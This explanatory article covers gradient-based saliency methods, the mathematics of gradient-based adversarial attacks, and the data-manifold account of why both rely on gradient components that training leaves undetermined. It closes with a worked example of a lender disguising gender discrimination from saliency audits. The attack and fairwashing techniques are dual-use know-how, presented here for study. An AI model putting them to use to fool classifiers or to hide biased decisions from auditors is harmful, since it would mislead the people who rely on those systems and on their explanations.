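# Why gradient-based explanations highlight the directions that adversarial attacks exploit

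## Input gradients, saliency maps, adversarial attacks and the data manifold

The input gradient of a machine-learning model is a list of derivatives, one for each input feature. Each derivative gives the rate at which the model's output changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. Explainability researchers use the gradient to make saliency maps that show which pixels, words or table columns most affect a prediction. Security researchers use the same gradient to build adversarial attacks, alterations to an input that a person can barely see but that change the model's answer.

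Saliency maps and adversarial attacks both use the input gradient, which the training data only partly constrains. Training examples vary in far fewer ways than the input format allows. Along directions in which they never vary, the gradient can take almost any value without reducing the model's accuracy on the data. A large value there looks like relevance on a saliency map, and it lets an attacker change the model's answer with a small change to the input. Researchers dispute how much of a typical gradient lies in these directions and whether real attacks depend on it.

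### The gradient of a prediction

A classifier takes an input $x$ made of $D$ numbers and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each of $K$ classes. It predicts the class with the highest of these logits, $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Explanation methods usually work on the logits. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which introduced the saliency map, uses them because a class's probability can also rise when the other classes' logits fall.

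The margin is the logit of the predicted class $c$ minus that of its strongest rival:

$$m(x) = z_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} z_j(x)$$

It is positive for as long as the prediction stands and reaches zero at a tie. (Theorists also use the word for the smallest such gap over a whole dataset, which is a different quantity.) Write $f$ for whichever output is of interest, a logit or the margin. The input gradient is then

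$$g = \nabla_x f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_D}\right)$$

Suppose a classifier sorts fish into adults and juveniles from two measurements, length $x_1$ and girth $x_2$, each recorded as a difference from the average fish. Let its logits be $3x_1 + x_2$ for "adult" and $x_1 + 2x_2$ for "juvenile". A fish at $(2, 1)$ has logits of 7 and 4, so the classifier predicts "adult" with a margin of 3. The margin is $2x_1 - x_2$ and its gradient is $(2, -1)$, so an extra 0.1 of length raises the margin by 0.2 and an extra 0.1 of girth lowers it by 0.1. The gradient of the adult logit alone is $(3, 1)$, so extra girth raises that logit even though it lowers the margin. An explanation therefore depends on which output one differentiates, as well as on the method.

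This model is linear, so every fish has the same gradient. In a neural network, the gradient $g$ differs from input to input, and the approximation $f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + g \cdot \delta$ is accurate only for a small change $\delta$. Computing $g$ takes only one backward pass through the network, using the same procedure as training.

### Four attribution methods

An attribution is any per-feature score meant to express how much that feature mattered. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) points out that the literature treats attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. That is unfortunate, because the formulas behind these words measure different things.

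The plain gradient is the simplest of them:

$$A_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A saliency map displays the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that if a score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image it is approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. They expected the pixels with large values to lie on the object, and to some extent they do. Using only the maps and a colour-based segmentation step, they drew boxes around objects in the 2013 localisation contest for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from object positions.

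Plain saliency maps are also speckled, with bright pixels scattered over places that mean nothing to a human eye. Multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature gives a cleaner picture:

$$A_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, described this "input times gradient" as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In a linear model without a constant term, the attributions add up exactly to the score. For the fish at $(2, 1)$ they are $(4, -1)$, which add up to the margin of 3. In images, a pixel with value zero gets an attribution of zero whatever the model does with it, so if black is zero, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Some of the added sharpness may also come from edges in the photograph rather than from the model.

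Neither formula copes with saturation, where a feature has already done its work and the output has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this with a network of one unit, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the plain gradient gives no credit to the only feature there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal (for images, usually a black one) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to $x$:

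$$A_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i\big((1 - t)\,x' + t\,x\big) \, dt$$

Here $g_i$ is the $i$-th entry of the input gradient, evaluated along the line from the baseline ($t = 0$) to the input ($t = 1$). With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore one half, and the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the full change in output. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

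A drawback of summing gradients along a path from a baseline is that the attribution can depend on regions where there are no data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), notes that the early part of a path from an all-zero baseline can lie outside the region the training data occupy, where training did not constrain the gradients.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, went after the speckle itself. They took a photograph and moved it a tiny distance in a random direction, so little that the start and end looked identical and the classifier stayed correct throughout. The derivative for a single pixel swung widely along the way. If gradients fluctuate like that, they argued, a local average means more than the value at any one point. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

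$$A_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best on their photographs, and using more than about 50 samples made little visible difference. Sarpong and Commey explain that the average gradient estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose output at $x$ is the mean output over noisy copies of $x$. (This doesn't hold if an implementation averages absolute values, as some do.) So the map is smoother partly because it describes a smoother function than the one that made the prediction.

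Whether that is an improvement depends on what the speckle represented, which Smilkov and colleagues said nobody can tell in advance. The scattered pixels might be central to how the network decides, or they might be a by-product of something superficial. With no correct answer to check against, they compared methods by eye. Sundararajan and colleagues had looked for better tests but gave up, because every test they could think of mixed together errors from unnatural test images, the model and the attribution method. They relied instead on axioms such as completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. Such axioms cannot show that the gradients used to compute the attributions have anything to do with the data.

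### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image $x$ and searched for the smallest perturbation $r$ that would make the network assign $x + r$ to another class, while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. They succeeded on every image they tried, for all the networks they studied. The altered images were hard for a person to tell from the originals.

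Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation rarely changes a network's prediction. One of their networks classified MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Perturbations tailored to each image, with an average size of 0.065 per pixel, made the network misclassify every training image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, more than four times as large, made it misclassify 4.3% of them. The network is vulnerable in particular directions, and random noise rarely points along one of them.

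"Smallest" needs a measure, and two are in common use. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_D^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank two perturbations differently by size. Shifting the fish at $(2, 1)$ by either $(-1, 1)$ or $(-1.2, 0.6)$ brings its margin to zero. The first shift is smaller in the ℓ∞ norm (1 against 1.2), but the second is smaller in the ℓ2 norm (1.34 against 1.41).

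In images the gap between the norms is much wider. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values. Changing every one by 1/255, one step on an 8-bit brightness scale, gives an ℓ∞ size of about 0.004 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.5. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method, uses the ℓ∞ norm because a digital camera discards differences below 1/255. A perturbation that stays under that limit at every pixel should therefore not change a sensible classifier's output, however many pixels it touches.

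Goodfellow and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers to a Potemkin village because they are convincing on naturally occurring data but are exposed as fakes at points that such data would almost never reach. To use that idea, we need some description of where the data are.

### The data manifold

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. The arrays that look like pictures of something form a surface called the data manifold, which has fewer dimensions than the space and leaves nearly all of it empty. Similarly, a dot on a curled sheet of paper hanging in a room takes three coordinates to place in the room but only two to place on the sheet. The data manifold rests on the assumption that only certain changes turn one natural image into another. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) gives the example of a photograph, which is still a photograph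 if its background changes colour but becomes static if its pixels change at random.

The surface can be known exactly for artificial datasets. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses dSprites, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel images of a square, an ellipse or a heart. Each shape varies only in size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position, so the images of one shape form a 4-dimensional surface, even though each image has 4,096 pixels.

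At any point on the sheet some directions run along the paper, and one sticks straight out of it. Directions along the surface are tangent directions, and those perpendicular to it are normal directions. A $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space has $d$ independent tangent directions and $D - d$ normal ones, so dSprites has 4 and 4,092. Any vector at that point splits into a part of each kind, and the input gradient is no exception:

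$$g = g_T + g_N, \qquad g_T = P g, \qquad g_N = (I - P)\, g$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto the tangent directions. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) applies this projection to explanations. The tangent component $g_T$ describes how the output responds to changes that occur in the data, while the normal component $g_N$ describes how it responds to changes that do not. The two components are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of $g$. In the dSprites space, a vector in a random direction would have, on average, 0.1% of its squared length in the tangent component.

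In the fish example, suppose $x_1$ is exactly twice $x_2$ in every fish the classifier has seen. The data then lie on a line with tangent direction $(2, 1)$. The gradient $(2, -1)$ splits into a tangent component $g_T = (1.2, 0.6)$ and a normal component $g_N = (0.8, -1.6)$, which is the longer of the two. Among these fish, a greater girth always goes with a higher adult margin, and the girth entry of $g_T$ is positive to match. The minus sign on girth in the full gradient comes entirely from $g_N$, which describes how the model responds to changes that move a fish off the line, where there is no data.

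Real data are messier. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) ran principal component analysis on two standard image collections. This method ranks the straight-line directions of a dataset by how much the data vary along each. One of the collections, CIFAR-10, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes.

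| Dataset | Values per image | Directions for 90% of the variance | Directions for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 86 | 153 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 | 216 |

Most of the variation fits into a small part of the space, but the last 5% is spread over the remaining 631 directions for MNIST and 2,856 for CIFAR-10, and it may be nonzero in all of them. So for real images, the distinction between tangent and normal directions is partly a matter of degree, because some directions have a lot of variation, some have very little, and some have none.

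Principal component analysis also fits only flat surfaces, so it needs three dimensions to contain a curled two-dimensional sheet. Methods that allow for curvature give much lower counts. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used the distances between neighbouring images to estimate 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. Such estimates can depend heavily on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to MNIST's images of the digit 1; seven gave between 8 and about 15, and the eighth gave 85. The images also may not lie on a single surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that the estimated dimension differs from class to class, which fits a set of separate sheets better than one.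 There is good evidence that image data is low-dimensional, but calling it a "manifold" in the strict mathematical sense is a convenient simplification.

The idealised version makes the problem with explanations easy to see. Anders and colleagues argue that training determines how a model behaves along the surface but does not determine how it behaves in the normal directions. Suppose a second fish classifier has the margin $1.5x_1$. It gives every fish in the data the same margin as the original, yet its saliency map leaves girth blank. Both maps are accurate about their own models, and no fish in the data could show which model to prefer. A feature marked on a saliency map may therefore reflect either the data or the model's behaviour where there are no data.

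## How explanations and attacks use the same gradient

To overturn a prediction, an attacker has to bring the margin $f$ down to zero. If $g$ is the gradient of $f$ at the input $x$, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by approximately $g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \, \delta_i$, so the best small attack makes this sum as negative as possible. A saliency map of the margin shows the absolute values of these same $g_i$.

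### The best perturbation of a given size

The best attack depends on how one measures size. Under an ℓ2 limit of $\varepsilon$, the attacker does best by moving directly against the gradient:

$$\delta = -\varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g \cdot \delta = -\varepsilon \, \|g\|_2$$

Under an ℓ∞ limit, every feature can move by up to $\varepsilon$ whatever the others do. The attacker therefore moves each one by the full amount, in whichever direction lowers the margin:

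$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i), \qquad g \cdot \delta = -\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = -\varepsilon \, \|g\|_1$$

In the ℓ∞ case, feature $i$ lowers the margin by $\varepsilon |g_i|$, or $\varepsilon$ times its value on the saliency map. In the ℓ2 case, it lowers the margin by $\varepsilon g_i^2 / \|g\|_2$. Its share of the total fall is then its share of the squared gradient norm, so the brightest features on the map account for more of the fall than in the ℓ∞ case.

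The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the ℓ∞ solution with the training loss in place of the margin. To raise the loss, the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the loss gradient to the input. For logistic regression, this is exactly the worst perturbation because the model is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel in this way by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. The same step made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test digits, which they took as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

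Both solutions are cases of one rule. Every norm has a dual norm, defined as the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a linear function with gradient $g$:

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} g \cdot \delta$$

The largest first-order change that an attack of size $\varepsilon$ can produce is therefore $\varepsilon \|g\|_*$. The dual of the ℓ2 norm is the ℓ2 norm, and the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states this result for the loss and uses it to explain why random noise does so little harm. An attacker gives each input change the same sign as the corresponding gradient entry, so all the contributions add up, whereas most of them cancel when the signs are random. If all $D$ entries of the gradient have the same size, matched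 signs change the loss about $\sqrt{D}$ times as much as typical random ones, or about 390 times as much for a standard ImageNet input.

Dividing the margin by the dual norm gives an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, $f(x) / \|g\|_*$. With many classes, the nearest boundary need not belong to the runner-up. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, therefore compute the ℓ2 distance for every rival and take the smallest:

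$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{z_c(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla z_c(x) - \nabla z_j(x)\|_2}$$

The norm an attacker uses can also affect the explanation. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs perturbed by attacks, reduces the dual norm of the gradient. For ℓ∞ attacks this is the ℓ1 norm, and penalties on an ℓ1 norm tend to drive many entries towards zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer and a method closely related to adversarial training, in the limit of very small attacks. In their experiments with deeper networks, training against larger ℓ∞ attacks made saliency maps sparser, while training against ℓ2 attacks did not.

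### A feature that never varies

Suppose a model has three input features, and $x_3 = 0$ in every training example, so the data lie in a plane. The model's margin is

$$f(x) = x_1 + 3x_3$$

At the point $(2, 0, 0)$, the margin is 2 and its gradient is $(1, 0, 3)$. The saliency map ranks $x_3$ first, even though $x_3$ has the same value in every training example. The map is accurate about the model, which responds three times as strongly to $x_3$ as to $x_1$. But on any input that resembles the data, the prediction depends only on $x_1$.

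An attacker who stays in the plane has to lower $x_1$ from 2 to 0, a distance of 2. An attacker who follows the full gradient can bring the margin to zero by shifting the input by $(-0.2, 0, -0.6)$, a distance of only $2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.63$. $x_3$ contributes 90% of the squared length of the gradient, so it accounts for 90% of the reduction in the margin. Under an ℓ∞ limit, lowering $x_1$ and $x_3$ by 0.5 each is enough, and $x_3$ accounts for 75% of the reduction.

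The ratio between the two ℓ2 distances depends on how much of the gradient lies in the plane. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) studies attackers who can move only within a chosen subspace. Such an attacker's progress depends on the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace, and is zero if the gradient is perpendicular to it. Here the projection onto the plane has $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%, of the gradient's length, so an attack that stays in the plane must move $\sqrt{10}$ times as far as one that can leave it.

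For a random subspace with $k$ of the $D$ dimensions, the projection keeps about $\sqrt{k/D}$ of the gradient's length. This helps explain why an attack called SimBA succeeds. Dohmatob and colleagues note that it fooled ImageNet classifiers more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of about 150,000. By the square-root rule, the projection onto those values would keep about a tenth of the gradient's length. The data manifold usually has far fewer dimensions than this 1,665-dimensional subspace. The dSprites surface, for example, has 4 dimensions out of 4,096, so if a gradient pointed in a random direction relative to it, the boundary would be about 32 times further away along the surface than along the gradient. Trained gradients need not be random in this sense, so the real ratio has to be measured.

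### Explaining a logit, attacking a margin

In practice, explanations and attacks often differentiate different outputs. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, for example, define the plain gradient method in terms of the predicted class's score, whereas attacks usually differentiate the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability $p_c$ that the model gives to class $c$. Its gradient is

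$$\nabla \ell_c = -\nabla z_c + \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j = -\sum_{j \neq c} p_j \, \nabla (z_c - z_j)$$

The right-hand side contains only differences between logits. With two classes, the loss gradient is the margin gradient multiplied by $-(1 - p_c)$, so both lead to the same attack. With more classes, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the margin gradients against each rival class, with more weight on the more probable rivals.

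A single logit's gradient can contain a term that has no effect on the model's predictions. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla h$, which can be anything. But the softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the probabilities, the loss and the margins stay the same, and so does every attack that uses them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that logit gradients are meaningless on their own.

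The three-feature model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose its two logits are $x_1 + 3x_3$ and 0. Adding $-3x_3$ to both changes them to $x_1$ and $-3x_3$, so the map for the predicted class becomes $(1, 0, 0)$. The suspicious feature, $x_3$, no longer appears in the map, but the margin is still $x_1 + 3x_3$ and the attacker still needs a perturbation of only 0.63. Adding $10x_2$ to both logits instead would put $x_2$ at the top of the map, even though it has no influence on the prediction.

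*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, a 2023 paper of that title, demonstrates the same freedom on VGG19, an image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps of the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image whatever the class, while heatmaps of the probabilities stayed as they were. (These heatmaps came from the last convolutional layer, not from the pixels.)

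The problem evidently also arises in ordinary networks, to which nobody has added such a function. Etmann and colleagues found that their bound relating robustness to saliency maps became much looser when they replaced the gradient of a logit difference with that of a single logit, so the two gradients evidently pointed in noticeably different directions. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also reports that the performance of gradient-based methods fluctuates significantly between logits and probabilities. Logits did better at locating the relevant region, so giving them up has a drawback.

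Srinivas and Fleuret offer a possible reason why logit maps look sensible when they could look like anything. A logit can be read as the logarithm of an unnormalised density, a rough model of what images of that class look like. Its gradient then points towards images more typical of the class. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and adjusted the training to bring this density closer to the data or push it further away. They then replaced the pixels that each map marked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy fell. Maps from the networks with the better density did best. They even identified the unimportant pixels of an ordinary network better than that network's own map did. A logit map may therefore resemble the object because the logits encode what such objects look like, which is different from how the network tells classes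 apart.

Using the margin removes the freedom to add a shared function, but gradients can still be unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss can also dominate its gradient. Adding a sine wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change a derivative by 10. This curvature problem affects explanations of any output.

### Attributions that reweight the gradient

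Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's distance from zero, and Integrated Gradients multiplies it by the distance from a baseline. An attacker has no reason to do this. The table gives the attributions for the three-feature model's margin at $(2, 0, 0)$.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Input times gradient | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from $(0, 0, 0)$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
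| Integrated Gradients from $(0, 0, 1)$ | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients from $(1.8, 0, -0.6)$ | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 |

Input times gradient gives $x_3$ a score of zero because its value is zero. This is the better description of the data, but someone using it to look for weaknesses would miss the feature that contributes most to the attack. The score also depends on where zero is on the feature's scale. If $x_3$ had been 1 in every example, and the model had subtracted 3 to compensate, the method would have given $x_3$ a score of 3.

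Integrated Gradients avoids that problem here if the baseline lies in the same plane as the input, because $x_3$ is then the same for both. It protects less fully when the data lie at an angle to the feature axes. The two fish classifiers, with margins $2x_1 - x_2$ and $1.5x_1$, agree on every fish in the data. For the fish at $(2, 1)$ and a baseline of zero, which lies on the same line, their attributions are $(4, -1)$ and $(3, 0)$. Both add up to 3, as completeness requires, but the split between length and girth still depends on the normal component.

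The last row of the table uses the nearest point on the decision boundary as the baseline, and $x_3$ gets 90% of the credit, the same as its share of the ℓ2 attack. Some attribution methods deliberately use a similar baseline. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* that a black image is an arbitrary baseline, whereas an adversarial example definitely changes the decision. These methods add up gradients along the path the attack took. Their maps can describe what would overturn a prediction, but if the attack leaves the data manifold, the path used for the explanation leaves it too.

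In practice, a sum replaces the integral in Integrated Gradients, which adds another error. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, calculated the exact values for three CIFAR-10 networks and found that the usual approximation was off by 25% to 45% on average.

### Attacks that take many steps

The fast gradient sign method takes one step and uses one gradient. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each:

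$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell_c(x^t))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back within the permitted distance of the original input. Only the first step uses the gradient at $x$, and later steps use gradients at other points, which the saliency map does not cover.

How much this matters depends on how nearly linear the network is over the length of an attack. Many networks are piecewise linear: their input space divides into regions, and the gradient is constant within each. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to compute exactly where a straight line crosses from one region to the next. They found that an image and its fast-gradient-sign version lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. They concluded that this refutes the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues'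 linear explanation.

Yet the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary works well. Etmann and colleagues compared it with the distance that a slow, optimisation-based attack needed on 1,000 images each from MNIST and ImageNet, and the two correlated closely on both datasets. They acknowledge that the boundary typically lies outside the linear region around the image. The estimate can still work because an attack can cross many linear regions without the gradient changing much overall.

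Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found further evidence by training CIFAR-10 networks in several ways, some with a penalty on the gradient's size and some on adversarial examples from many-step attacks. For small perturbations, of 0.5% of the pixel range, vulnerability followed the average gradient norm almost exactly, whichever training method they used. The gradient at the input therefore indicates fairly well how easy a prediction is to overturn. It indicates less reliably which features a many-step attack will change. In Etmann and colleagues' tests, such attacks consistently found smaller perturbations than a search along the first gradient alone.

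### Gradient size and input dimension

The ℓ1 norm has one term for every feature, so large inputs give an ℓ∞ attacker more to work with. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that if the weights of a linear model have an average size of $a$, an attack changes the output by $\varepsilon a D$, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs $D$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this in 2018. Engineers usually start training from random weights with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, to keep signals from growing as they pass through the network. The total is then

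$$\|g\|_1 \approx D \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}} = \sqrt{D}$$

They proved that this scaling holds at the start of training for a wide class of networks, almost regardless of architecture. To test whether it also holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. The ℓ1 norm still grew with $\sqrt{D}$, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Making the sides 8 times as long gives 64 times as many inputs, so the ℓ1 norm should be 8 times as large even though each individual derivative is 8 times smaller. People commonly rescale saliency maps to fill the brightness range, which would hide both changes.

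Copying pixels adds no information. Every block of copies has a single colour, so differences within a block are directions in which the data never vary. For a network with random weights, one can calculate that the part of the gradient that is uniform within each block keeps the same ℓ1 norm at every image size. All the growth in the norm therefore comes from the part that varies within blocks. This fits another finding by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, that strong adversarial training removed the dependence on image size, as if the network had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

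But copied pixels are an artificial case, because a real high-resolution photograph contains detail that a small one lacks. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, shrank large images to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks on three datasets and measured the mean squared change per pixel that an attack needed to succeed 90% of the time. As the images got larger, the change needed for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on photographs of food and more than 20 on pictures classified by which image generator had made them.

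If gradients kept their initial scaling and margins stayed the same, the required change would fall in proportion to the number of pixels, or 39-fold. For the undefended networks on those two datasets, the fall ranged from under 7-fold to about 130-fold, so the direction of the effect is consistent, but the square-root law is only a rough guide to its size. The fall also depends on measuring distortion per pixel. For the most robust networks, the total ℓ2 length of the perturbation increased because there were many more pixels to change.

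Researchers still dispute why networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Several theorists have blamed the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, in which most points of a widely spread distribution lie close to any sizeable region, including the region of another class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes are not widely spread. The volume each class occupied shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose, which violates the assumptions of the theorists' theorems and makes their guarantees vacuous. Vulnerability still increased with resolution, and the researchers leave open whether the networks' architecture or the interplay between geometry and data is responsible.

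## Gradient components that the training data leave undetermined

The two fish classifiers with margins $2x_1 - x_2$ and $1.5x_1$ give the same output for every fish in the data but weight girth differently. Anders and colleagues proved that if the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input, any smooth classifier has counterparts that give the same output everywhere on that surface but can have almost any saliency map.

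### Data on a flat surface

Suppose that every data point satisfies the equation $n \cdot x = b$, where $n$ is a vector perpendicular to the surface. Take a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x + c$ and add a multiple of this equation to it:

$$\tilde f(x) = w \cdot x + c + \lambda \, (n \cdot x - b)$$

The bracket is zero at every data point, so the outputs there are the same for any $\lambda$, but the gradient changes from $w$ to $w + \lambda n$. For the fish, $n = (1, -2)$ and $b = 0$, and $\lambda = -0.5$ turns the gradient $(2, -1)$ into $(1.5, 0)$.

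Each of the $D - d$ independent normal vectors can have its own multiplier, so the normal component of the gradient can be set to any normal vector. The tangent component can't change, because it determines how the output varies from one data point to the next. The training data therefore leave the normal component undetermined, and it can differ between two models that give the same outputs on all the data. Test accuracy can't distinguish these models, because the test data lie on the same surface as the training data.

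Unlike the shared logit function of Srinivas and Fleuret, which cancels out of the margin, a new normal component changes the margin at points away from the data, where an attacker can exploit the change.

DNA sequences, unlike most datasets, obey an exact linear equation. Networks in genomics usually represent each position in a sequence by four numbers, with a 1 for the nucleotide that is present and a 0 for each of the other three, so the four numbers always add up to 1. If all four derivatives at a position increased by 5 and a constant 5 were subtracted from the network's output, its predictions on every real sequence would therefore stay the same.

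Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, measured how far trained networks' gradients tilt away from this surface. On synthetic sequences, the angle exceeded 30° at about 20–40% of the positions in each map, 45° at 10–20% and 60° at 5–15%. Results on real protein-binding data were similar. The researchers concluded that the learned functions largely align with the surface, since the angles centre on zero. That seems generous, because by this measure the trained gradients are not much better aligned than random ones. The angle of a four-entry gradient pointing in a random direction would also centre on zero, and it would exceed 30° at 39% of positions, 45° at 18% and 60° at 6%.

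Time series can have the same redundancy, because one reading often predicts the next. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares two forecasting models that make the same predictions on all the data, in which the second reading is always a fixed multiple of the first. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all give the first reading a score of zero for one model, but 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25 respectively for the other.

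The paper counts this as a failure, on the principle that two models should get the same attributions if they agree on all the data. Whether to accept that principle depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know which readings drive the forecasts on ordinary data has good reason to accept it. But an engineer who worries about a faulty sensor needs to know that the second model responds to the first reading, because a fault can break the usual relation between the two readings.

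### A lender that hides its reliance on gender

Anders and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary bank that decides on loans by logistic regression. The model uses gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman), with weight 0.9, and income, scaled so that the highest income is 1, with weight 0.1. Income can move the score by at most 0.1, so every man gets a positive score and every woman a negative one. The discrimination is visible in the gradient, $(0.9, 0.1)$.

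Gender and income vary independently in the data, so the bank can't alter these weights without altering its decisions. It creates the freedom it needs by adding a redundant feature, the tax that each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Every applicant now satisfies $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes} = 0$, which gives the normal vector $(0, 0.4, -1)$. The bank adds 1,000 times this vector to its weights:

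$$(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 1000 \, (0,\ 0.4,\ -1) = (0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000)$$

Every applicant keeps the same score, but gender's share of the total absolute gradient falls from 90% to less than 0.1%. Input times gradient also makes gender look unimportant. For a man with an income of 0.5 who pays 0.2 in tax, the attributions are 0.9 for gender, 200.05 for income and −200 for taxes. They add up to his score of 0.95, as they should, but the gender bar would be almost invisible on a bar chart.

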